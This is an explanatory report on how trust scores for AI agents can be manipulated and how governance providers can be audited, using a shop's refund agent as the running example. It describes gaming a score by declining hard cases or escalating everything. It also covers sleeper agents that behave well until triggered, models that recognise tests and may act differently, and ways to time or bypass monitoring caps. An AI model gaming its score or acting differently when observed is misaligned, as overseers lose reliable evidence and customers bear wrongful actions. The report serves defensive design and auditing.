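*Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models* (Such) describes a seller who deals honestly on small sales and then uses the good reputation to cheat on large ones. A dishonest operator of an AI agent could do the same, as could an attacker who takes over an agent with a good record. The agent's data would then show a sudden jump to amounts far above any in its history. A score that counts only the number of actions would be the same after 500 clean refunds of $10 as after 500 clean refunds of $400.

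The usual defence is to include the value of each transaction in the score. *AgentValve* (2026), a design for authorising payments between agents, adds that a reputation score by itself does not limit the money at risk. The shop could therefore also cap the size of refunds. Suppose the cap starts at $50 and doubles after every 119 clean, audited refunds near the current cap, the number needed to support a violation rate of at most 2.5%. The agent would reach $400 after three doublings, or 357 refunds. An honest new agent would have to go through the same process even if it could handle $400 refunds from the start, and at a shop with few large claims it might never finish.

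### A bad record and a new identity

An operator can also retire a badly scored agent and register the same program under a new name, which researchers call whitewashing. Hoffman and colleagues warn that scores based only on bad events are especially vulnerable, because a newcomer scores as well as someone with years of good conduct. GaaS is close to such a system, since an agent with no violations has a perfect score whether it has taken one action or a thousand. In Microsoft's guide, a new agent with a verified sponsor starts at 600, so re-registration benefits any agent with a lower score.

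A new agent that appears soon after an old one stops, with the same owner, instructions and tools, is a sign of manipulation. KYA's fingerprints for the two agents would differ because each includes the agent's identifier, so the provider has to compare the other fields separately.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, showed that cooperation can survive when identities are easy to replace if newcomers accept worse treatment at first. They consider some of this disadvantage unavoidable. If Microsoft's new agents started at 300, re-registration would help only agents below 300, but every honest newcomer would need 6 to 30 days to reach 600, depending on how fast its score rose. *Avoiding Whitewashing in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Resource Sharing Network* (2013) proposes adjusting the starting score to the estimated level of abuse, so that newcomers start low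 only when whitewashing is common.

Entry fees work too, but a high fee also keeps honest participants away, as Such notes. For business agents, it seems better to attach part of the record to the owner, whom the provider can usually identify. The drawback is that an owner who replaces a faulty agent with a sound one keeps some of the bad record.

### Many identities and ratings from allies

In a Sybil attack, one actor uses many false identities. An agent's operator may use them to praise the agent, or a competitor may use them to criticise it. Scores that include other parties' opinions, like the peer reputation in Hood's draft, are the most vulnerable. A score based on logged actions is harder to manipulate this way, but an operator could still fill the log with easy requests from invented customers.

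The best field data come from ERC-8004, a public system for registering and rating agents on blockchains. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues studied more than 150,000 ratings on three blockchains up to May 2026. They traced which account had first funded each reviewer and flagged groups of reviewers funded by the same account.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged | Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | Median cost of moving an agent's score past 90 out of 100 |
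|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

Shared funding doesn't prove manipulation by itself, since unrelated people may get their first funds from the same company. But Xiong and colleagues also found reviewers who rated the same agent repeatedly, and groups that went from agent to agent giving the same scores and labels. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent.

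Manipulation is so cheap partly because most agents have few ratings. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, the number of perfect ratings of 100 needed to raise the average to 90 is

k = n(90 − m) / (100 − 90)

An agent with 20 ratings averaging 85 needs ten fake ratings to manipulate its score, but the median agent in the study needed only one. If the score were the median rating instead of the mean, an attacker would need to control about half the ratings to set it at will. Requiring proof of a real transaction for each rating would also help, although a new agent with few customers would then wait longer for its first rating.

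Allied agents can still make real transactions with each other and exchange good ratings. These groups can be detected because their members deal almost exclusively with one another. *AGNT2* (2026), a proposed blockchain for agents, gives more weight to a history with many different partners and requires a deposit for each identity, so creating ten false partners requires ten deposits. Both measures can hurt honest agents. A document checker that works only for the shop's refund agent has one partner and would score poorly, and a small operator may struggle to pay the deposit. Statistical filters that discard unusual ratings don't require deposits, but according to Such, they usually assume that most ratings are fair. If most are false, the filter may remove the honest ones.

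*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) aims to make false endorsements cost real money. It rates a seller through chains of payments that start with the buyer. Suppose the buyer has paid a translation service $10, and another customer has paid the same service $4 and a new document checker $50. In the simplest version, this chain gives the document checker a rating of $4, the smallest of the three amounts. A dishonest document checker could cheaply inflate the $50 by paying itself, but to raise the $4 it would have to spend real money at the translation service.

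A test of the idea used 66 million payments made over 157 days. For 23.6% of buyers, one version gave first place to the new seller they chose next, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by number of customers. Manipulating a buyer's ratings cost about 20% of what that buyer had spent, roughly 23 times as much as under a standard rule that recommends what similar buyers chose. That may still be a small sum, because the average buyer in the data spent only about $37. Newcomers also get no rating until they share a customer with a seller the buyer already uses. Payments show only that customers came, so the rating can't replace a record of whether an agent follows its policies.

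### Testing Microsoft's safeguards

Microsoft's calibration guide lists several rules against gaming the score. One limits an agent's gain to 50 points a day, so an agent that starts at 600 needs at least six days to reach 900. Without this cap, the guide's formula would give an agent with a clean record and valid credentials a score of 1,000 almost at once.

The guide also requires seven days of observation before an agent moves up a tier. An agent starts in the standard tier and must pass through the trusted tier, which begins at 700, to reach the top tier at 900. The guide doesn't specify whether each promotion needs its own seven days, so the total wait could be seven days or 14. Because the guide ties permissions to the score rather than the tier, an agent could reach 900 on the sixth day and delegate to other organisations before its first promotion, unless the software holds the score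 back.

A patient operator can wait two weeks. Neither rule considers how many actions the agent took or how hard they were. An agent that handles five simple requests a day would have 70 clean actions after 14 days, which is compatible with a violation rate of 4.2%. The limits also apply to each agent separately, so an operator could prepare several at once. Inactivity can't take an agent in the top tier below 700, so the operator could also keep an agent with a good record in reserve. Requiring a minimum number of audited actions of the relevant type would address the first weakness, and a combined limit for all of an owner's agents would address the others. This would also slow promotion for honest operators, especially those whose agents have little work.

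Penalties are supposed to apply immediately, and simulations support this. *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies*, by Sirur and Muller, found that attackers clearly do better when news of their conduct spreads with a delay. But Microsoft's penalty for a violation takes only 17.5 points off the total. At the recovery rate of 10 points a day, an agent that broke one policy every two days would regain each loss before the next. The service also can't penalise violations it hasn't detected. If the shop learns of wrongful refunds only when a bank reverses them 14 days later, a limit of $2,000 a day on unreviewed refunds would cap the exposure at $28,000.

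The last rule forbids agents from changing their own scores. This is necessary but protects only the number. The operator still chooses the policies, the weights and often which events to record. ERC-8004 has a similar rule that forbids owners from rating their own agents, but the high share of flagged reviewers suggests it achieves little.

### Agents that behave well until triggered

Waiting periods don't help against sleeper agents. DynaTrust defends against them by weighting unsafe actions more heavily than safe ones, so agents lose trust faster than they gain it. If one unsafe action counts as much as ten safe ones, an agent that attacks in every fifth action settles at a score of about 0.29, just below the removal limit of 0.3. An agent that attacks in every twentieth action settles at about 0.66, so it isn't removed.

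Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on teams of agents that write code together, some of which were sleepers. The tests covered all 20 combinations of four software frameworks and five models, with five ordinary programming problems for every harmful request. DynaTrust blocked 92.4% of attacks on average, compared with 48.7% for AgentShield, an earlier defence that judges each interaction separately. These figures exclude the roughly 7% of attacks that the models refused on their own. The paper reports that DynaTrust blocked more than 86% of attacks in every combination, but its results table lists one at 85.4%.

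In another test, DynaTrust ran without its trust scores but kept its other checks. Averaged over the 20 combinations, the share of attacks blocked fell to about 80%, and false alarms rose from about 2% to 7%. The scores helped, but most of the protection came from checking the current instruction. This makes sense because a sleeper agent has a clean record before its first attack, so its score can't predict that attack.

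The test may also have been easier than real use. The same small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the attacks and did the first round of screening, which could have made the attacks easier to recognise. They were frequent, whereas a real sleeper might act only once.

### Records gathered under observation

An agent might also behave well because it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether records of AI conversations and tasks came from tests or real use. Their AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best. The models were asked to make this judgement, so the results don't show whether they consider the question during their work or act on the answer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal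 activity of six models and found that it distinguished tests from real use in all of them.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews work in which changing a model's awareness of a test altered its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models. It also cites a 2026 study of open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing explicit statements about being tested had at most a small effect on their answers. Still, one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

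Reading the agent's written reasoning won't reliably show whether it suspects a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely wrote that they suspected one, but cautions that some probably notice without writing it down.

The main question for a trust score is whether the agent will keep working under the conditions in which it earned the score. If the governance service checks every refund before and after promotion, the agent's record under observation is reasonable evidence of how it will handle later refunds. The risk is greater when the score comes from a test environment, or when the promotion itself changes the conditions because the shop removes the manager's review in response to a good score.

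The shop can test for this by randomly choosing which refunds a manager reviews in advance and later auditing both groups in the same way. The auditor should compare the agent's decisions before any correction by the manager. Suppose the auditor finds the agent was wrong in 10 of 1,000 reviewed cases and 25 of 1,000 unreviewed ones. If review made no difference, a gap this large would occur only about 1% of the time, so the shop should base the agent's limit on the unreviewed cases. The agent should see the same signs of review during the test as in ordinary work, because the test can reveal a difference only if the agent can tell which refunds a manager will review.

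### What the score rewards in honest agents

A badly designed score can also distort behaviour when nobody intends to cheat. Suppose the score is the share of handled cases without errors. One agent handles 900 routine refunds with a 1% error rate and 100 disputed ones with a 20% error rate, so it makes 29 errors in 1,000 cases and scores 0.971. Another agent handles 900 routine refunds with a 2% error rate and declines all the disputed ones, so it scores 0.980. The second agent scores higher even though its error rate on routine refunds is twice as high.

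An agent may end up avoiding hard cases even if it doesn't know its score. This can happen when the shop tries several versions of the agent's instructions and keeps the one that scores best. The shop can reduce this risk by comparing agents on the same type of task and recording the cases they decline.

When an agent can finish a task only by breaking a policy, Microsoft's formula penalizes it more for giving up than for breaking the policy, unless the service also treats the violation as an anomaly. A failed task takes 100 points off the task-success part, which has a weight of 0.25, so the total falls by 25 points. A policy violation lowers it by 17.5. The guide doesn't specify whether passing a case to a person counts as a failure. If it does, the refund agent would lose points for correctly sending an $899 refund to a manager.

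Hood's draft handles this better by including correct escalations in an agent's behavioural history. Someone has to judge which escalations are correct, because an agent that earned credit for every one could improve its score by sending everything to a manager. The shop could review a random sample of cases, including some the agent settled alone. Suppose 20 of 200 sampled cases needed a manager, and the agent escalated 16 of them plus nine it could have settled itself. At $5 a review, the nine unnecessary escalations cost $45. A single wrongful $899 refund among the four missed cases would cost about 20 times as much, so the score should penalise a missed escalation far more than an unnecessary one.

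## Auditing the governance provider

Every defence against manipulation depends on the governance provider applying it correctly and honestly. But the provider can itself distort a score, through a bug, a careless employee or a wish to keep its paying customers happy. An auditor can divide an audit of the provider into five questions.

| Question | How the provider could fail | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
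| Did the service see every action? | Some refunds took a route around it | Compare its log with the payment company's records |
| Did it apply the stated rules? | It used an old $1,000 limit instead of $500 | Replay past decisions against the stored rules |
| Did it record truthfully? | Someone deleted a violation afterwards | Chained logs, with copies of the hashes held elsewhere |
| Did it compute the score as published? | The code ignores the published weights | Recompute scores from the raw log |
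| Is it independent of those it scores? | It earns more when its customers' agents score well | Examine its owners, fees and other products |

A good answer to one question is little evidence about the others. For example, a service that receives only half the refunds can still apply its rules perfectly to that half and keep an error-free log of it.

How much an auditor can check depends on who hired them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes systems that one organisation governs from those that several organisations share under agreed rules, where none has direct control over the whole system. A shop that runs its own governance service can give an auditor access to the code and logs. A payment company that accepts scores from a hundred shops can't give its auditor access to the shops' code and logs unless the shared rules or its contracts allow it.

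### Finding actions the service never saw

To check that the service handled every action, an auditor needs a record that the provider doesn't control. Cryptography can't show this, because the service can't sign an action that bypassed it. If the payment company's statement lists 1,000 refunds and the governance log has only 988 of them, 12 bypassed the service. A refund that appears in the log but not on the statement may have been made up to raise the agent's trust score.

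This works well for payments because a second company records them. No bank records an agent's reads of customer data, so the auditor has to compare the governance log with the database's own access log. The comparison is much weaker evidence if the same provider keeps both logs.

### Chained logs and who can forge them

In a chained log, each entry carries a hash that depends on its own content and on the hash of the entry before it. KYA, the trust layer from Quadri, computes the hash of entry number *i* as

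h<sub>i</sub> = H<sub>K</sub>(h<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ e<sub>i</sub>)

where e<sub>i</sub> is the entry, ‖ joins two pieces of text, and H<sub>K</sub> is a hash function that uses a secret key K. In Quadri's example, a bank's agents process a loan application, and someone later edits the result of the sanctions check. The edited entry no longer gives the hash that the next entry builds on, so the verification program reports a break at that point.

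The chain reveals edits to recorded events but not events that nobody recorded. It also misses some deletions. If someone removes the last few entries, the rest still form a valid chain. KYA starts a separate chain for each run of an agent, so deleting a whole run breaks no other chain. And when a chain's earliest entries are missing, KYA reports a "clean cut", the normal result of clearing out old records. The auditor therefore has to check that the missing entries were old enough to delete, and compare the chains with a list of runs from another source.

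The secret key is a bigger weakness. An auditor needs it to verify the log, but anyone who holds it can also change an entry and recompute every later hash, leaving no sign of the change. The paper claims in one passage that the operator can't rewrite the record, but elsewhere it assumes a trusted operator who holds the key. The chain does protect against an intruder who gets into the database but not the key store.

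The auditor should also check that the operator set a key. If the operator didn't, KYA generates a random key for the running program and gives one warning. Once that program stops, the key is probably gone, and nobody can verify the entries it signed.

Quadri proposes two upgrades as future work. One is threshold signatures, which split the power to sign among several parties. The shop, the provider and an auditor might each hold a share, and signing would require any two of them. The other is to register the latest hash with an outside notary, such as a timestamping service or Sigstore Rekor, a public log for software signatures. For now, KYA customers who need outside verification publish the hash to a separate transparency log themselves.

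A transparency log is a public list that its keeper can add to but not secretly change. Suppose the provider publishes the log's latest hash every midnight. If it edits Tuesday's entries on Friday, they will no longer match the hash from Tuesday night. The hash reveals nothing about customers. But the provider can still alter Tuesday's entries until midnight, and the hash won't expose an entry that was false from the start. Someone also has to compare the entries with the hashes, because publishing them deters very little tampering if nobody checks.

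### Receipts and replay

Signed receipts help an auditor check whether the service applied the right rules. AgentBound, the framework in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, issues a receipt containing the proposed action, the exact version of each rule set, the separate judgments, and the final decision, which follows the strictest judgment. The rule sets cover the agent's access rights, its owner's instructions, and the target website's description of what the action does. In the sample receipt, an advertising agent proposes to launch a campaign. Its access rights permit this, but the owner's rules require a review, so the final decision is "review" and a human has to approve the launch.

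The agent signs the receipt first. The service then signs the whole package, including the agent's signature and the decision, so any later change invalidates the service's signature. To replay a decision, the auditor verifies the signatures, fetches the rule versions listed in the receipt, runs the action through them again and compares the results. A receipt that shows an $899 refund, a $500 limit and the decision "allow" would fail. A computer can run these checks on every receipt, so the auditor doesn't need to sample.

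Replay can't detect false inputs. If the service recorded the $899 refund as $499, the replay would produce the same approval. The agent's signature offers some protection, but the shop runs the agent, so a shop and provider working together could sign a false record. The payment company's statement would expose the false amount. Replay also needs rules that always give the same answer for the same inputs, so it doesn't work for services like DynaTrust that rely on a vote among language models. The sample receipt shows that a human had to approve the campaign but has no field for whether anyone did, so the auditor needs a second record to check that.

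The paper goes too far in presenting AgentBound as replacing trust with independent verification, because the design assumes that no action can bypass the service, that the signing keys are safe, that the service is uncompromised and that nobody can delete receipts. An auditor would have to check each of these assumptions by other means. The paper also contains no test results yet.

The auditor can recompute scores in much the same way, by picking some agents at random, applying the published formula to their raw logs and comparing the results with the scores the provider issued. This would quickly reveal a mismatch like the one between Microsoft's documentation and its Rust code, but a score can pass this check and still be a poor forecast.

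### Submitting known violations without warning

An auditor can also test the live service by submitting known violations. The provider shouldn't know when the test happens or which accounts it uses. For the refund service, the auditor could invent customers and orders, then have a test agent request refunds on the 20th day, refunds above $500 without approval, and exports of a fake customer list. Any refund that gets through goes to an account the auditor controls, so a missed violation costs the shop nothing.

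For each attempt, the auditor checks whether the service blocked it, logged it accurately and lowered the score by the published amount. AgentBound's escape rate is a suitable measure for the blocking:

escape rate = violations that took effect / all violations attempted

Unlike in KYA's 89% detection rate, a violation that the service flagged but let through counts as a failure.

If the service catches all 300 violations in a test, its miss rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for an agent's clean record. One miss raises the bound to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. These bounds apply only to the kinds of violation in the test. If the auditor divides the 300 evenly among six kinds, the bound for each kind is 5.8%, even if the service catches all 50 violations of that kind.

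The attempts also need to test different things. Three hundred requests for amounts between $501 and $800 all test the same comparison, and a computer that gets it right once will get it right every time. A more useful set would include split payments, foreign date formats, refunds in another currency and requests that arrive during an outage.

The auditor should mix in legitimate requests too, because a service that blocked everything would catch all 300 violations. If the service wrongly blocks 6 of 300 legitimate requests, its false alarm rate is about 2% and could be as high as 3.9%. Legitimate requests also make the test harder to recognise, because a new agent that only breaks rules would look suspicious to any provider that wanted to behave well for an audit.

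The trust score can interfere with the test. Under AgentCap's default settings, three violations in a row confine a new agent, and the service then refuses all its requests, whatever they contain. An auditor submitting 300 violations would need about 100 test agents, or long stretches of compliant work between violations. Otherwise, the later blocks would show only that the agent had a low score.

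The shop has to agree to all this in advance, and its contract with the provider should allow unannounced tests. Only a few people at the shop should know the dates. Afterwards, the provider has to remove the test data from any statistics it publishes. Even a perfect result can't show whether the shop's real agents can bypass the service, because the test agent sends its requests through it.

### Competing score issuers

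A relying party could also protect itself by choosing among several providers. Hood bases the AGTP-TRUST draft on this idea and invites both new companies and the large credit bureaus Experian, Equifax and TransUnion to start scoring agents. Each issuer would keep its own formula and sign its scores.

Before using a score, a relying party has to verify the signature, confirm that the score lies between 0 and 1, check its age, and check that it accepts scores from that issuer. The recommended maximum age depends on the action the agent is about to take.

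| What the agent wants to do | Maximum age of the score |
|---|---|
| Read data | 24 hours |
| Run something with no outside effect | 1 hour |
| Change data or make a transaction | 5 minutes |
| Delegate with elevated authority | 1 minute |
| Pay for something | 30 seconds |

These limits stop an agent from presenting an old, better score. They fit poorly with the draft's recommendation that issuers may wait up to five minutes between updates for agents that make payments. If an issuer waited the full five minutes each time, an agent would have a valid score for payments only 10% of the time. The limits also restrict only the age of the score, not the age of the evidence behind it, so a score computed ten seconds ago may still omit a wrongful refund that the bank will reverse next week.

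Hood recommends that issuers publish their formula, weights and update schedule. Hood acknowledges in the draft that the protocol can't stop a compromised issuer, and so also suggests that relying parties use scores from several independent issuers, that issuers put their scores in a transparency log, and that an outside body track issuers' reputations.

Using several issuers is a good idea, but the draft doesn't yet support it well. It allows a score only inside the agent's identity document, which one issuer signs. It leaves three things to a later version: a separate score document that would let a second issuer give its opinion, rules for combining scores, and rules for how issuers recognise each other. Issuers may also be less independent than they look. If they all compute their scores from the same governance log, none of the scores will reflect a refund that the log omits.

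The draft has little authority yet. Version 03 came out on 30 October 2026 and expires on 3 May 2027 unless a new version replaces it. It is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes internet standards. No working group has adopted or approved it, and it is labeled an early working draft. Its author, Hood, works for a company called Nomotic. The June 2026 version requires agents in the highest identity tier to come in a package format called ".nomo", and the October version lists the tiers as unchanged. This doesn't make the design wrong, but a standards body would probably want to look at who benefits from that requirement.

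### The record of credit bureaus and rating agencies

The three US credit bureaus compete with each other and have decades of experience with scoring, but they still make many mistakes. In a study that the US Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress in 2012, about one in five consumers disputed an error in at least one of their three credit reports and had it corrected. For about one in twenty of all consumers in the study, the corrections changed a credit score by more than 25 points.

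US law gives consumers the right to dispute an entry in their credit report, and the bureau usually has 30 days to investigate. That would be too slow for an agent that can lose its payment rights within seconds. Hood counts dispute handling among the skills that credit bureaus would bring, but the draft doesn't give a procedure for agents. A provider could make a provisional decision within hours, mark the entry as disputed in the meantime, and send the corrected score to everyone who received the wrong one.

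The comparison with credit bureaus also fails because the evidence comes from a different kind of source. Lenders report a borrower's payment history and have no reason to make the borrower look good, whereas an agent's history comes mostly from a governance service that its own operator chose and set up.

The operator usually pays for that service too. The shop benefits from a generous score and can switch to a provider that gives one, whereas lenders buy many of the credit scores they rely on and lose money if a score is too generous. In the bond market, companies also pay the agencies that rate them. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that this arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

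To judge a provider's independence, an auditor can ask what share of its income comes from its largest customers, whether it also sells agents, and whether its fees depend on the scores. The auditor can also compare the scores of customers who are about to renew their contracts with those of similar customers who aren't. The main conflict of interest would disappear if payment companies, rather than shops, paid for the scores. The payment companies would probably pass the cost on to the shops, but the shops would no longer choose who scores them.

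### What existing certificates cover

A provider may answer questions about its reliability with a certificate. Four schemes were the most relevant in late 2026.

| Scheme | What it examines | Who does the examining |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | A service company's general controls | An audit firm, under the US accounting profession's rules |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages its AI systems | An accredited certification body |
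| STAR for AI | Security controls for AI services | The company itself at Level 1, an outside auditor at Level 2 |
| AIUC-1 | A particular AI agent | AIUC tests the agent, and an audit firm reviews the evidence |

Companies generally pay for their own audits. Zeltser notes that they also choose their own auditors for SOC 2 and AIUC-1, and that audit firms compete for repeat business. Promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already hurt the credibility of SOC reports.

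As their organisers and auditors describe them, none of these schemes compares a provider's trust scores with what the agents did next. SOC 2 may come closest to checking how the scores are calculated, because its optional processing integrity category covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately. A shop could ask its provider to include this category and name the scoring software in the audit's scope.

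#### STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI program is based on a list of 247 control objectives in 18 areas, according to Linford & Co's *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*. At Level 1, a company fills in a questionnaire about its own controls, and it can add a badge if its answers pass an automated check. No outside auditor is involved, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*. A business that finds a provider in the public registry therefore needs to check the provider's level.

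Level 2 began in November 2025 and at first required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. Companies can now also build on an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which covers information security, or a SOC 2 report. For the two ISO routes, the auditor must submit the result, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* (2026). This should make it harder for a company to list a certificate it doesn't have.

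In April 2026 the scheme's organisers announced an annex on catastrophic risk for failures that the existing controls don't fully address, according to Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tells auditors to confirm that customers don't rely solely on their providers' audits. So the shop would still have to check its own settings, such as whether its agent can reach the payment system without going through the service.

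#### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is the only one of the four designed around the behaviour of agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. According to Schellman, the first accredited audit firm, AIUC runs the technical tests, which cover risks such as hidden instructions, data leaks and unsafe tool calls. AIUC repeats these tests every quarter, while the audit of policies and controls is annual. Quarterly tests are frequent for a certificate, but a model can change more often than that while keeping the same name.

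The scheme is a poor fit for a governance provider because it certifies agents, not the services that score them. Zeltser adds that it doesn't define "AI agent", so the company decides what to submit. The scheme's logging requirement is relevant to both agents and scoring services, but the typical evidence is modest. The copy of the standard on myctrl.tools lists screenshots of logging code or settings, or a few sample entries. These show that a log exists, but not whether it is complete, which could be checked by comparing it with outside records.

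AIUC also has several roles that a cautious buyer might prefer to separate. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps companies fix their gaps before testing them, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. AIUC's founders argue that the insurance keeps them honest, because AIUC loses money if a certified agent causes damage. This argument is reasonable, and rating agencies had no comparable incentive. How strong the argument is depends on how many certified companies buy the insurance and how much of each loss AIUC bears itself.

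The number of audit firms is growing. Sensiba lists six, including itself, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises the certificate too. More firms give companies more choice, but may also put more pressure on auditors to be lenient. IT Brief Australia reported that companies can now display the certificate in the STAR registry, which makes it more visible. A shop that relies on the certificate should ask which agent, model version and tools the audit covered, and request the latest quarterly test results.

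### Who pays when the service fails

If the governance service lets a harmful action through, the people affected will usually seek a remedy from the shop. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice from its chatbot and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but a shop would be unwise to assume that buying a governance service transfers its responsibility to the provider.

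The shop may recover some of its losses under its contract. Software contracts often limit the provider's liability to the fees for a certain period. Suppose the shop pays $12,000 a year and the contract caps liability at one year's fees. If the service wrongly allows forty refunds of $450, the shop loses $18,000 and bears $6,000 of it. If the service allows a data leak that costs $1 million, the shop bears $988,000. A cap like this leaves the shop with most of the loss from a rare disaster, so it shouldn't give its agent dangerous permissions just because the provider promises to block misuse.

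Good records make it easier to decide who was at fault. If a replay shows that the service misapplied a correct rule, the provider made the mistake. If the service correctly applied a rule with the wrong limit, whoever set the limit is at fault. If the refund bypassed the service, the contract should already specify who was responsible for closing the other route.

A payment company that relied on a bad score is in a weaker position, because it may have no contract with the provider. Rating agencies in the United States have long defended their ratings as opinions, and a provider might try the same argument. To protect itself, the payment company could require the provider to promise it directly, for example, that agents scoring above 0.98 will have a wrongful refund rate below 2%, with compensation if the rate is higher. A provider that had never tested its scores against later behaviour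 would probably refuse, so a refusal would be some evidence that the scores are untested.

### Depending on one provider

When many operators share a provider, its mistakes affect all of them at the same time. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has described dependence on common providers and unexpected changes by them as risks of AI in finance. AIUC agreed in its reply to the board. The same risks apply to governance services.

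Suppose a hundred shops use the same governance provider. Each shop's agent has a trust score of 0.98, based on its recent actions, and the shop cuts the agent's refund limit if the score falls below 0.97. The provider then updates a shared rule, and the new version wrongly flags another 3% of actions. The scores soon fall to about 0.95, and all hundred shops cut their limits at roughly the same time, although no agent has changed. Managers then have to approve thousands of refunds by hand.

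KYA's ban on loosening the provider's defaults would make this harder to undo. But its customers normally approve each recommended change first, so some of them have time to notice the problem. A provider can also send a new rule to a few customers first and compare their violation rates before and after. The shop can keep the previous version of the rules and a written procedure for working without the service.

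A second provider is useful as a backup only if it can take over quickly. It would need its own connection to the agent's tools and a recent copy of the rules. Running both services all the time costs more, but it lets the auditor examine the decisions on which they disagree.

### Moving the record to another provider

A shop that can't take its agent's record elsewhere will find it hard to leave a bad provider. Quadri's design does fairly well here, because the software is open source and operators can read and export the evidence. If the company behind it shut down, a shop could keep running the service itself, whereas a customer of a proprietary cloud service might lose both the log and the score.

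Trust score formulas differ so much that a new provider would have to recompute the score from the raw log. This works only if the log has the details the new formula needs. GaaS, for example, uses the type and severity of each violation, which are missing from a log that records only "blocked" or "allowed". The shop should therefore export the full log entries, the rules in force at the time, the agent's approved definitions and the public keys for checking any signatures.

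The new provider also has to decide whether to believe the record. With KYA's current chain, it could verify the log only with the secret key, which the shop has had all along. The shop could also leave out every run that went badly, because each run has its own chain and the rest would still pass verification. A regularly published list of all runs, with the final hash of each, would expose the gaps. Without one, the new provider could reasonably treat the old record as the shop's claim and retest the agent before relying on it.

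If an issuer under Hood's draft shut down, its last scores would be too old for payments after 30 seconds and for any purpose after 24 hours. The shop would need a new issuer ready in advance, or relying parties willing to accept the agent without a score for a while. The shop's contract with the old provider should also require it to keep the original log for as long as customers can dispute a refund, and to answer an auditor's questions about the log after the shop has left.
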